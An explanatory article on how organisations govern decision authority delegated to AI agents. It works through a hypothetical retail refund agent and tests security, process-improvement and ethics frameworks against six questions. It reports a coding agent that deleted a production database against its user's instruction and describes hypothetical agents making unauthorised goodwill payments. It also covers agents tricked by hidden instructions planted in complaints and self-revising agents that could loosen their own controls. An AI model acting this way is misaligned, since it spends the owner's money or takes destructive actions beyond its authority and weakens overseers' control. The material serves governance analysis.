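# Governing decision authority delegated to AI systems

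## What it means to delegate a decision to an AI system

Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting the system's answer take effect without a person deciding each case. A bank does this when software approves a loan without a loan officer seeing the application, and a shop does it when software pays a refund. The practice is older than current AI, but it is spreading to new kinds of work. *The Mills Review*, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in July 2026, describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

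*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes how large organisations usually delegate decisions. The board sets strategy and hands key functions to management. Management writes rules for front-line staff to apply and gives them discretion in cases the rules don't cover. When an AI system makes the front-line decisions instead, developers turn management's objectives into something the machine can pursue, and the machine derives its own rules from data and applies them to customers. The guide adds that this is not delegation in the legal sense, because an algorithm is not a legal subject.

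It also holds that all discretion is lost once a machine deals with the customer. That was a fair account of the scoring models of 2022, but it is a poor fit for AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps using other software. An opinion article on ITWeb, a South African technology site, gives the example of an instruction to resolve complaints quickly. An agent given that instruction has to decide whether to explain the policy, send a replacement or refund the customer, so whoever wrote the instruction has handed over discretion, perhaps without meaning to.

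### Recommendations and decisions

Someone can step in before a recommendation takes effect, but a delegated decision may already have changed the customer's account or spent the money by the time anyone sees it. This difference does not depend on how sophisticated the system is. A crude rule that rejects every application below a certain score makes decisions, while a very good model whose analysis a loan officer reads before acting only recommends. Refusals are also decisions. If staff see only the claims that software lets through, the software has decided the claims it turned down.

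A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to handle 2,000 refund requests a day. The agent can pay refunds of up to £200 on purchases made in the previous 30 days. A member of staff would need three minutes to check each request, at a cost of £2, and each wrongly paid refund costs the retailer £80. The retailer has a financial reason to delegate, because checking every request would take 100 hours of staff time a day and cost £4,000, as much as 50 wrongly paid refunds.

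### Capability, autonomy, permission, authority and accountability

People discussing AI agents use these five words interchangeably, which causes much confusion. Buiting's University of Groningen thesis, *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI* (2026), distinguishes four of them roughly as this section does. The fifth, permission, needs its own definition because in everyday speech it covers both what a computer lets someone do and what an employer allows.

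Capability is what a system can technically do with its model, tools and data. Autonomy is how far it chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step human direction. If the retailer's agent could read a complaint, find the purchase and work out the correct refund, but had to wait for a clerk to approve it, the agent would have the capability but very little autonomy. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all use AI but do not let it decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. These firms' systems are probably another example of capability without much autonomy, though how well they would trade unsupervised is not public.

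Permission means technical access, or what the connected computer systems allow an AI system to do. Suppose the refund agent runs a whole investigation alone, choosing which records to open and what to ask the customer. It has a lot of autonomy, but if its login to the payment system is read-only, it cannot issue a refund.

Authority is what an organisation has formally decided a system may decide or do, with limits and conditions. Permission is what the system's technical access allows, which is often more than it has authority to do. The ITWeb article describes a hypothetical agent that pays a refund in seconds. The finance department later finds that the purchase fell outside the refund window and the customer never returned the item, but the payment system had not blocked the refund. Similarly, a login that allows payments of up to £1,000 gives the retailer's agent permission to make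 a £450 refund for which it has no authority. Buiting concludes that a highly capable, highly autonomous system may be operating well within its approved scope or far outside it, and that no technical description can establish which.

Accountability is the duty of a named person or body to answer for how an organisation grants, uses and withdraws authority. An organisation can approve a system without assigning this duty to anyone. The ITWeb article raises the question of who has to answer for the mistaken refund: whoever set the agent up, the engineers who gave it access to payments, or the manager who approved it. Buiting found a similar problem at the Dutch arm of CGI, an IT services company. CGI had AI councils, a risk matrix and a responsible-AI framework, but responsibility for designing, deploying, monitoring and changing systems was so spread out that it was unclear who owned decisions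 about the systems' authority over time.

That finding rests on thin evidence, two interviews in one company. It still carries some weight because CGI had more governance than most companies, so inexperience is a poor explanation for it. Much of the authority there was informal from the start, embedded in design choices and workflow settings, a condition Buiting calls implicit delegation.

The alternative to implicit delegation is a grant of authority, the recorded act that gives a system authority and states that authority's scope, limits, owner and expiry. A grant also allows escalation to be defined precisely, as passing a case to a person because it falls outside the system's authority.

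### How common delegation is

The most detailed recent count comes from British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran jointly with the FCA and published on 26 October, drew 196 responses. Of these, 105 covered the full questionnaire, including the questions about agents. Among those 105 firms 80% had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). A firm could report several uses at once:

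| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Do actions take effect without a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | No |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | Yes, inside the rules |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% | Yes, except where an action needs human approval |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | Yes |

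The 2% figure that led press coverage, about two firms, is too low as a measure of delegation. Nearly half the firms had an agent that carries out actions within predefined rules, and such an agent can make decisions that no person makes case by case. The retailer's agent, with its £200 limit and 30-day window, would belong in that row rather than the last.

But many of the actions in that row may be trivial, such as sorting documents. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. The retailer's type of arrangement would be familiar to these firms, but its use for refunds would be rare, since a refund is both a payment and a customer outcome. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) also interprets the results to mean that most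 agents recommend, while people decide and execute. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the results describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

Other surveys give far higher numbers. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, which found agents at 62% of financial firms and some autonomy at 93% of those, or about 58% of all financial firms surveyed. In Britain, only 2% had "broad autonomy". The most likely explanation is that the two surveys set different thresholds for autonomy.

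Some of the variation must also come from who was surveyed. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) covers 1,754 business and government leaders and reports that 41% of their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions and 21% let them initiate financial transactions. EY sells advice on such controls, and its sample extends well beyond banks and insurers. The evidence suggests that narrow delegation is already common, while estimates of consequential delegation depend heavily on how the question is worded. The figures also count what agents do, not how many organisations formally decided to allow it.

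### How a deployed system changes

An organisation grants authority to a system as it is on a particular day, but many systems later change. A continuously learning system is one whose behaviour changes after deployment, which can happen in three ways.

The most familiar way to update a model is to retrain it at intervals. Every month, for example, the retailer's developers might refit the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to recent refund requests. Each round produces a distinct version, which the retailer can test before it goes live. If an outside supplier provides the model, the retailer may not be able to choose when this happens. Members of the Bank of England's Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a forum for regulators and industry, discussed how little control firms may have over changes that vendors make, often at short notice.

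In online learning, the system adjusts its weights slightly after each case or small batch of cases, in whatever direction would have produced a better result. No version lasts long enough to be fully tested, and how the system changes depends on how "better" is measured. Suppose the refund agent learns from whether a customer complains again. Generous refunds prevent complaints, so each one counts as a success, and the agent grows steadily more lenient even though nobody has edited a rule.

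A system can also change while its weights stay fixed. Many agents run on a language model that their owner never retrains, but they keep notes from earlier cases and consult them later. A manager may rewrite an agent's instructions, or a developer may connect a new tool, perhaps one that issues store credit, which the £200 limit on refunds does not cover.

The number of organisations running systems of this kind is hard to establish. In a survey of 300 banks by FT Longitude and two vendors, SAS and Microsoft, 36% said they continuously retrain or update their models, which could cover more than one of these routes. According to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), only 19% monitored in real time for drift, which occurs when a model's behaviour gradually moves away from what its owners tested.

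Most changes to a system don't affect its grant of authority. Buiting separates changes that stay within the authorised scope from authority-altering changes, which widen or shift what a system in effect decides. A monthly retraining that makes the refund agent better at spotting false claims would normally stay within its grant, while the store-credit tool plainly would not. A harder case is an update after which the agent passes only 2% of requests to staff as suspicious, down from 10%. Every refund it pays is still under £200 and inside 30 days, but it now decides 160 more requests a day. Buiting lists a changed escalation threshold as a possible source of altered authority. If the update does alter the agent's authority, it calls for re-authorisation, a fresh decision on whether the changed system keeps its authority, and the organisation needs some form of change control to notice this.

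### A test of coverage

Organisations that delegate decisions to AI already follow frameworks for security, quality, ethics and risk. A framework may do a great deal for the safety or fairness of a system and still leave its authority unexamined. Six questions make up a coverage test for telling the two apart:

1. Who granted the authority?
2. Over which decisions?
3. Within what limits?
4. When must a case go to a person?
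5. Which changes void the grant?
6. Who can withdraw it?

A framework covers a question if an organisation that follows it faithfully has to answer that question. Only allowing for an answer is weaker, since an organisation could then comply fully without answering the question.

The retailer's rule, "Refunds up to £200 within 30 days", looks sensible but omits a lot. It identifies the decisions and sets the limits, but it doesn't specify who granted the authority, who can take it away, or what happens when something changes. It only partly covers escalation, because it doesn't specify whether a request for £250 should go to a member of staff or be refused outright.

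Opinions differ on whether such gaps call for anything new. Some hold that existing frameworks are enough. Four British regulators, including the FCA, said jointly in October 2026 that existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to personal AI agents, and that a firm stays responsible no matter how autonomous its agent is. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, spoke in November of a "new age of delegation" but did not ask for new regulations, because the risk that an agent will depart from its principal's wishes is an old one. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that most participants from regulated firms at roundtables in late 2025 saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules.

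Buiting argues that delegated authority should be governed in its own right, with its own records and reviews. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said that safeguards such as kill switches may be needed, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

The camps overlap. The FCA is not seeking new powers over AI for now, but it plans to work with industry on a framework for agentic finance that would cover delegated authority. A person can also think that the law needs no additions and that most firms still have a lot to write down.

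## What cybersecurity frameworks control

Cybersecurity frameworks constrain an AI agent's actions more tightly than any other frameworks organisations already follow, because they lead to controls that can block an action before it takes effect. The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary list of outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and auditors certify organisations against it. Zero trust is an approach to system design in which software checks each request against a policy before letting it through, even when the request comes from inside the company's network.

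All three rely on controlling access. The Cybersecurity Framework's main entry on the subject, PR.AA-05, calls for organisations to define access permissions in a policy, enforce them and review them, according to csf.tools' *PR.AA*. It names the principles of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task needs, and separation of duties, which splits a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. OSA's *AC-05 Separation Of Duties* matches separation of duties to PR.AA-05 and to two controls in ISO 27002, the companion guide to ISO/IEC 27001, so the requirement for separation of duties is much the same whichever framework an organisation follows.

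### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent for a refund of £190 on a coat she bought 12 days ago. The agent first has to identify itself to the retailer's other systems. Many people give an agent their own login. NIST's August 2026 blog post, *Back to the Future*, criticises this habit for leaving gaps in accountability. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* explains that the log shows an employee's account opened a record, but not whether the employee or an agent did it.

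The agent then has to prove its identity, a step called authentication. A long-lived key is the quickest method to set up, but the payment system will accept the key from anyone who has it. Short-lived tokens that work only for a narrow purpose are safer. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

The next control is authorisation, which in security means deciding whether to permit an action. NIST's rule on least privilege already extends to software, since the text on csf.tools' *03.01.05* covers users "or processes acting on behalf of users". The refund agent should be able to read purchase records and issue refunds, but not access payroll. A careful retailer would also write its two limits into the payment system. When the agent requests a £190 refund, a policy engine (a program that compares requests with written rules) allows the payment after confirming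 that the agent is known, the operation is permitted, the amount is under £200 and the purchase is less than 30 days old.

This check has to run outside the model. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports guidance from specialists at AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They warn that people can get an agent to ignore the instructions in its prompt, and they recommend blocking every use of a tool unless a rule allows it. They also recommend sending high-impact actions to a person, however confident the model is.

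Finally, the payment system logs the refund, and monitoring software checks for unusual activity. If it finds any, security staff can revoke the agent's credentials. The AWS and SANS specialists advise collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the detection rules, because tools that model human users misclassify agents' behaviour. Detection is even harder when the credentials are genuine. Guidance issued by six national cyber agencies in May 2026, quoted in Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, describes how an agent with too much access can do harm under a trusted identity and leave logs that "appear legitimate".

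### Where access control stops

Now suppose the agent pays 500 refunds of £190 in a day, for a total of £95,000. Every call is allowed, because each comes from the right agent with a valid token and meets both limits. The policy engine checks each payment separately, and no rule covers the total or tests whether a customer deserves the money. If all 500 refunds were mistakes, perhaps because people had shared online a complaint that gets the agent to pay, the retailer would lose more than it would cost to have staff check every request for three weeks.

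Monitoring might catch this if someone had thought to watch for refunds bunched just under the limit, since 500 payments in a day may be normal for an agent that handles 2,000 requests. If the agent was already too generous while the retailer collected its 30 days of data, the detection rules would treat that generosity as normal.

Separation of duties is the closest the frameworks come to a remedy. *03.01.04*, NIST's rule as published on csf.tools, addresses "abuse of authorized privileges", which is close to the problem here. In a shop without AI, one clerk might approve a refund and another release the money. But NIST's rule concerns the duties of individuals, so the retailer could comply while one agent does both jobs. Adding a human approver would bring back the cost that led the retailer to delegate. A second agent would be cheaper, but if it ran on the same model, it might well accept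 the same false story.

The missing cumulative limit is much easier to fix than the missing judgement. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) already classes "spending beyond an assigned budget" as a security threat, alongside using a permission that nobody granted. A payment system can enforce a cumulative limit once someone has set it, but the frameworks don't require anyone to set one.

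A rule is less suited to deciding whether a customer deserves a refund. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a review of 24 sources on AI agents, proposes a test for which requirements software can enforce as an agent works. The software must be able to observe the event, the rule must be precise enough to apply automatically, and there must be time to intervene. A cap of £20,000 a day passes easily. "Refund customers we have treated badly" fails because it is too vague to apply automatically, and refining access rights would not fix that.

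### Damage done with valid credentials

In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent that companies had connected to their customer records in Salesforce. They used the tokens to take data from more than 700 organisations, according to Kovalsky in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*. The attackers did not need to break into Drift itself, because the tokens already gave more access than any single task required. Least privilege would have reduced what each token exposed, and tokens that worked only for their rightful holder would have been of little use to the attackers.

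Kovalsky, who works for the security vendor Netskope, attributes such cases to "authority drift", although the account describes a change in an agent's permissions rather than its authority. A developer connects an agent to a new tool, the agent gains the access that comes with it, and nobody reviews the agent's combined access.

Unlike the Drift agent, a coding agent from the software company Replit was itself at fault. In July 2025 it deleted a production database, the live data behind a working application, although its user had told it to make no changes. The instruction was only text and did not restrict the agent's access. Read-only access to live data would have prevented the deletion. The AWS and SANS specialists also recommend keeping backups that an agent's credentials cannot access, to limit the damage if prevention fails.

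Both incidents support the view that existing frameworks are enough, since an organisation that followed them faithfully would have avoided most of the harm. The £95,000 case is different because the access was exactly what the retailer intended. It is hard to know how often that happens, because an organisation might not report a run of bad but permitted decisions as a security incident. Even incidents that do qualify can stay hidden. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, writes that some involving agents this year went unnoticed or unreported for months, though Parnes co-founded a security company and has a commercial interest in the claim.

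### Extending authorisation to carry authority

Access rules offer a stronger defence of the security approach than past incidents do. They can do much more than allow or refuse each login, and could specify most of a grant of authority, including its scope, its expiry and the person behind it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a June paper from a Huawei research centre in Germany, works this out in detail.

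Ibrahim and Li address weaknesses in OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one application act for a user in another without the user's password. The contents of an OAuth token are fixed once a server issues it, and the standard works poorly when one agent passes work to another. Ibrahim and Li instead record who has delegated what to whom as links in a graph, which software checks at every request.

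In the retailer's case, a customer service manager who can issue refunds might delegate that power to the refund agent until 6 pm. The agent inherits only her permission to pay refunds, and loses it at six. It can delegate in turn, such as by having a second agent read complaint letters. The manager could limit the length of this chain, make the delegation conditional on something like location, or require several people to approve it. The agent also needs an active session in the right scope, which is a bounded area of work such as refunds for the British shops.

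An agent may act only if it passes two tests at once:

*agents allowed = agents active in the right scope ∩ agents with a valid chain of delegation from a person who holds the permission*

The symbol ∩ means that an agent must belong to both groups. Suppose a complaint letter contains a hidden instruction to pay out £200. The agent that reads letters may be fooled, but no chain gives it permission to pay, so the payment fails. The protection is weaker if the deception reaches the refund agent, which has that permission.

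Ibrahim and Li proved that adding agents in this way leaves people's existing permissions unchanged. They also proved that an agent gains access only if a person holds the permission, an unbroken chain of valid delegations links that person to the agent, and a session is active in a matching scope. If the manager's delegation expires and no other chain leads to the agent, the next check fails. The guarantee is useful only if every action passes through a checkpoint, which an organisation has to arrange itself.

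Tests on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack measured how much agents slow the checks. The largest test had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 recorded relationships, and its median check took under 7 milliseconds. Some checks were much slower, and the average rose to as much as 2.2 times what it was without agents. Real companies' data may be messier, but speed is not a serious objection, because a refund can wait far longer than that.

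The more important limit is that the proof traces an agent's permission back to a person who holds the same permission, but not to a decision by the employer that software may use it. A clerk whose login allows payments of up to £1,000 could pass that full permission to an agent, and every check would succeed.

The basic model doesn't add up payments either. In discussing approval by several people, Ibrahim and Li say they do not claim a general counting operator. A daily cap on refunds would need another program to keep the total and supply it as a condition. That seems quite feasible, so the reply succeeds on enforcement, but someone still has to decide what the grant contains.

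### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is still working on standards for the same problem. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for views on how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and on how an agent might prove its authority to perform a specific action. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

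In a separate project, NIST is adapting its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and received over 1,400 comments (NIST, *Discussion Essay*, 2026). According to the security vendor Keyfactor, the draft calls for agents to have traceable identities, defined permissions and continuous monitoring. In slides for a May workshop, NIST (2026) listed "unapproved or unintended actions" among the risks of agents and mentioned plans for agent-specific security controls.

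The clearest statement so far came on 27 October, when Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out principles for systems that manage agents' identities. There are ten, and Biometric Update's summary includes minimal, temporary and revocable access, a record of actions that the agent cannot alter, and human involvement when the stakes rise. They also keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet meet all ten, and its practical guide is still to come. In November the project's page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments. ("SI", for super intelligence, is now the US government's term for AI.)

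If this work succeeds, a payment system will be able to verify which agent is making a request, on whose behalf and with what permission, but the retailer will still have to decide which refunds an agent should settle.

### Answers to the coverage test

An organisation could write all six answers into the access policy that PR.AA-05 calls for, but the frameworks require only some of them.

| Question | What the cybersecurity frameworks require | Covered? |
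|---|---|---|
| Who granted the authority? | Control over who gets access, but no record of who decided that software should make the decisions | Partly |
| Over which decisions? | A definition of the systems and operations an agent can reach | No |
| Within what limits? | The minimum access for the task, with no limit on totals | Partly |
| When must a case go to a person? | Escalation of security incidents only | No |
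| Which changes void the grant? | Reviews of access and risk checks on system changes | Partly |
| Who can withdraw it? | A way to remove access, which also stops the decisions | Yes, in effect |

In the Cybersecurity Framework, escalation means alerting the right people to an incident. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) argues that the framework assumes human operators who coordinate step by step, whereas an agent acts within bounds its designers chose beforehand. A £250 refund request is not a security incident, so the framework does not cover whether it should go to a member of staff.

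Cybersecurity frameworks only partly cover changes to the agent because access reviews follow changes in access. The examples in Cloudaware's *PR.AA-05* include reviewing privileges when someone changes roles or leaves. Connecting the refund agent to a store-credit tool would require a new permission, which a reviewer could notice. But an update that makes the agent pass fewer requests to staff doesn't change its permissions, and a check on the update's security risks could easily miss the change in behavior.

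Withdrawing an AI system's authority is the best control the frameworks offer, though many organisations may be unable to do this. Zuplo cites a survey by the security vendor Kiteworks in which 60% of organisations could not quickly shut down a misbehaving agent.

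## What process improvement frameworks control

Process improvement frameworks deal with how reliably an organisation gets its work right, so they come closer to the question of whether a customer deserved a refund, which access rules could not settle. ISO 9001 is the international standard for quality management, and auditors certify organisations against it. CMMI (Capability Maturity Model Integration) rates how well an organisation manages its processes. Six Sigma projects use statistics to find and remove the root causes of recurring quality problems, as course material from Saylor Academy describes. ITIL is guidance on running IT services, and its change management practice, now called change enablement, covers how staff alter live systems.

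CMMI, Six Sigma and ISO 9001 all assume a process that people have defined and can repeat. Staff measure the results, look for the causes of variation, and try to reduce it. ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), the final draft of the new ISO 9001, is for organisations that need to show they can "consistently provide products and services" that meet customers' and legal requirements. ITIL's change practice protects this consistency by controlling changes to the systems that do the work.

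ISO 9001 arranges this work as a cycle called plan-do-check-act, and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, uses the same cycle. The retailer would plan by writing a refund procedure and setting a target for errors. It would then run the procedure, check a sample of the results, and act on whatever caused the mistakes before starting again.

CMMI describes how far an organisation has got with process improvement. In the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Levels of Capability and Performance*, an organisation at level 0 may not finish its work, and one at level 1 finishes it but often late and over budget. At level 2 managers plan and control each project, and at level 3 the whole organisation follows common standards. Level 4 adds numerical targets and statistical control, and level 5 adds continuous improvement on that stable base. A retailer at level 4 would probably keep a control chart for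 its AI refund agent.

### A control chart for the refund agent

Walter Shewhart developed control charts at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, according to IEEE's *Control charts*. The charts help staff tell ordinary variation from variation with a cause worth finding.

Suppose the refund agent gets 4% of its requests wrong. Most of these errors are small, such as a miscoded reason or an amount that is slightly off, so delegation still saves the retailer money. Each day staff check a random 400 of the 2,000 requests against the refund procedure, which costs £800. They find 16 errors on average, but the number varies by luck. The standard error measures how much the error rate in a sample varies in this way:

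*standard error = √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.0098, or 0.98 percentage points*

The retailer draws a centre line at 4% and control limits three standard errors on either side, at about 1.1% and 6.9%. A day's sample with 5 to 27 errors falls within the limits, while 28 errors would call for an investigation. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* puts the chance of a false alarm with such limits at 0.27% when results follow a normal distribution, or about one a year for daily samples. It also warns that something can be wrong with a process even when every point is inside the limits. For example, if 25 points in a row fell above the centre line and the next five below it, staff should look for the cause.

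The chart works well for detecting a rise in the error rate. If a faulty update raised the rate to 10%, almost every daily sample would cross the upper limit. At 6%, about one daily sample in four would cross it, so staff would probably notice within about a week.

### Goodwill payments that nobody authorised

Suppose the agent learns that a small extra payment calms customers whose parcels arrived late. It starts adding £15 to their refunds, and soon does this for 300 customers a day. That costs the retailer £4,500 a day, more than having staff check every request. Nobody gave the agent authority to make these payments, but the payment system allows them because each total is under £200 and each purchase is recent.

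About 60 of the 400 requests in the next sample include a goodwill payment. Staff check that the purchase was less than 30 days old, that the customer was entitled to a refund and that the agent calculated the refund correctly. They find the usual 16 or so errors, and the chart stays in control. If the retailer tracked complaints instead, its figures might even improve, because the customers are content.

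The chart misses the payments because it counts only departures from the specification as defects. Each point on this kind of chart is the share of items that fail to conform, as SAS's *The SPC Procedure* explains, and somebody has to decide beforehand what conforming means. The retailer's specification describes a correct refund but not who may decide to pay a customer anything else, so a correct refund with an extra £15 passes. If the specification had also included "no payments other than refunds", about 18% of the sample would have failed and the chart would have signalled on the first day.

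Control limits are calculated from an agent's own past results, so an agent that is "in control" is behaving much as it did before. That isn't evidence that anyone approved of its behavior. iSixSigma, a site for quality professionals, notes that control limits are independent of specification limits and of what customers expect.

A quality manager could fairly object that the retailer charted the wrong thing. A chart of the average amount paid per request might have shown a jump, and NIST describes charts that combine several measurements. A well-run team would probably track money as well as errors, and might well find the payments this way.

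A quality team would then have to decide whether the payments were a fault or an improvement. It could reasonably recommend keeping them and adding them to the procedure, because one of ISO 9001's stated aims is to enhance customer satisfaction, and the payments do that. But whoever controls the money has to decide whether the retailer wants an agent to give away £4,500 a day, because quality measures can't determine that.

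### Agents that rewrite their own procedure

A control chart also needs a process that stays the same long enough to provide a baseline, but some agents now revise the process themselves. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) study agents that change their own prompts, memory, workflows and code, and keep the accepted revisions for later work. They conclude that reliable use needs continual validation, with independent safeguards for consequential actions.

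*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write software, describes the basic loop. An agent does a task, and the record of that task is used to propose a changed version of the agent. If the proposal is accepted, the changed version does the next task; otherwise the old version does. The survey also explains that success at one task is weak evidence for a change, because an agent can fix a fault and still draw the wrong general lesson from it. The test of an update is therefore whether it helps with later tasks.

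In some designs, an agent runs most of this loop. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes an "Evolution Agent" that studies records of other agents' work, diagnoses failures, and proposes, evaluates and promotes revisions. This is very close to plan-do-check-act, with software in place of the quality team. The revisions can include changes to permission rules, so an improvement project could alter the limits on the agents it was meant to improve.

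*Ouroboros* (2026), which presents a coding agent that develops itself, treats self-improvement as a safety problem because the process that makes the agent better at its tasks can also expand its autonomy or weaken the controls on its later actions. The agent's design therefore protects governance files from its ordinary editing tools and treats a switch to a different underlying model as a configuration change that needs an audit.

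These designs come mostly from software development, where tests give quick feedback, and a refund agent may never get so much freedom. According to *MOSS* (2026), many self-evolving agents can edit only text such as prompts, skill files and memory. The paper argues for letting them rewrite their source code as well. But an agent that can edit only text can still cause the goodwill problem, for example by writing in its memory that "£15 usually settles a late delivery".

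Even a revision that reduces errors can make the chart signal. If the agent rewrote its procedure and cut its error rate from 4% to 1%, a typical sample would contain four errors, just below the lower limit, and the chart would signal on most days. The retailer could recalculate the limits around the new average, which would put the upper limit at about 2.5%. But if it did so automatically after every revision, the limits would follow the agent's error rate even when it rose.

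In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found the same dilemma in simulations of agents that learn from one another. Charts with a fixed baseline flagged legitimate learning, while charts with a moving baseline missed an agent that turned hostile slowly enough. They conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

### Change approval, ownership and separation of duties

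Someone who works in quality or IT management might argue that these frameworks already control authority, because staff need approval to change a live system, each process has an owner, and people other than those who do the work also check it. This is a good argument, particularly for change approval.

ITIL gives every type of change a "change authority", the person or group who authorises it. Metro State University's *Change Enablement*, a guide to the practice as set out in ITIL 4, distinguishes three types:

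- **Standard changes** are routine and low-risk, and go ahead without a new assessment because someone has authorised them in advance.
- **Normal changes** need an assessment in proportion to their risk, and then approval.
- **Emergency changes** get a faster decision, with a full review afterwards.

The rule for standard changes closely resembles a grant of authority, because someone has decided that a defined class of actions may go ahead without separate approval each time. Connecting the refund agent to the store-credit tool would probably be a normal change, so a named person would have to approve it. This approval offers more than access control does, because the approver can consider what the tool is for as well as the login it needs.

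But the practice exists to get IT changes made successfully, and its signs of failure include outages and changes that staff have to reverse. An approver who follows it will ask whether an update might break the payment service, but does not have to ask whether the agent will make more decisions afterwards. The update after which the agent passed fewer requests to staff could easily be approved, since nothing broke.

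Monthly retraining might not even be assessed individually. Burby, who ran the change process at Mars, the food company, writes in *ITIL AI Governance (Version 5)* that a change can become pre-approved once it has happened several times and looks low-risk. After a few months without problems, the retailer could reasonably make retraining a standard, pre-approved change, and the next round might alter the agent's authority. The agent's own notes may never reach an approver, because nobody files a change request for them. Karu, a co-author of ITIL's guidance on AI, writes in ITIL's *Governing AI in organizations* that even when responsibilities and escalation are in place for an AI tool, things often break when work processes change unannounced.

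Owning a process doesn't necessarily include the authority to delegate its decisions to software. The 2015 text of ISO 9000, shown alongside its replacement in ISO's *Quality management* (2026), includes a suggestion to "establish authority, responsibility and accountability for managing processes". ISO 9001 requires top management to assign authority to relevant roles. A retailer might therefore make its customer service manager the owner of the refund process. She could redesign the procedure and would have to answer for its error rate, but the finance director might regard letting software give away the company's money as a separate decision.

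Separation of duties would have the best chance of catching the goodwill payments. Caetano and colleagues describe the three lines of defence, the version common in large companies. The business unit serves customers and manages its own risks, a separate compliance team checks that staff follow the rules and use their discretion reasonably, and internal auditors report to the board. A compliance officer who reviewed the agent's discretion, rather than its accuracy, would ask who had allowed the £15 payments. This review is harder with an AI system than with a clerk, because the system may not have readable rules or keep readable reasons for its decisions. Separation of duties also comes from the company's wider risk management, so a retailer could run a control chart and an ITIL change process without it.

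PeopleCert, which owns ITIL, accepts that its older guidance falls short. Its *ITIL AI Governance* (2025) calls traditional IT governance "insufficient for AI" and lists who holds decision-making power among its four main concerns. A system that handles thousands of loan applications an hour can't wait for a person to approve each one, so PeopleCert recommends that people set boundaries in advance, including thresholds at which a person must step in. It wants organisations to adapt their existing structures, which puts it between the two camps.

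PeopleCert sells certification in this guidance, so it has a commercial reason to find the older material lacking. The guidance is also optional. ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained* places the AI governance publication outside ITIL's core, so an organisation could follow the change practice faithfully without reading it. The certification company LRQA reports that the 2026 edition of ISO 9001 also strengthens the requirements for planning, monitoring and reviewing changes, but those requirements apply to changes to the quality management system, and a change in an agent's behaviour might not count as one.

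### How the process frameworks answer the coverage test

The answers below combine the four frameworks and leave out PeopleCert's optional guidance on AI.

| Question | What the process frameworks require | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Who granted the authority? | People with authority over processes and changes, but no record of who let software make the decisions | Partly |
| Over which decisions? | A defined process, which shows what work the agent does but need not rule out other decisions | Partly |
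| Within what limits? | Requirements for results, with no limit on what the agent may commit | No |
| When must a case go to a person? | Investigation of faulty results, but no rule for cases outside the agent's authority | No |
| Which changes void the grant? | Assessment and approval of changes that someone has recorded as changes | Partly |
| Who can withdraw it? | People who can alter the process or reverse a change | Partly |

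Reversing a change to an agent doesn't withdraw its authority. If the retailer rolled back the update that led to the goodwill payments, the previous version of the agent would keep deciding refunds. The process owner could probably take that work away from the agent altogether, but the frameworks don't require the retailer to decide in advance whether she may do so alone, or who would handle 2,000 requests the next morning.

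## What AI ethics frameworks contribute

AI ethics frameworks cover how people affected by a decision are treated. A quality team might keep an AI refund agent's £15 goodwill payments because customers liked them, but an ethics reviewer would also ask whether customers who never complained had lost out.

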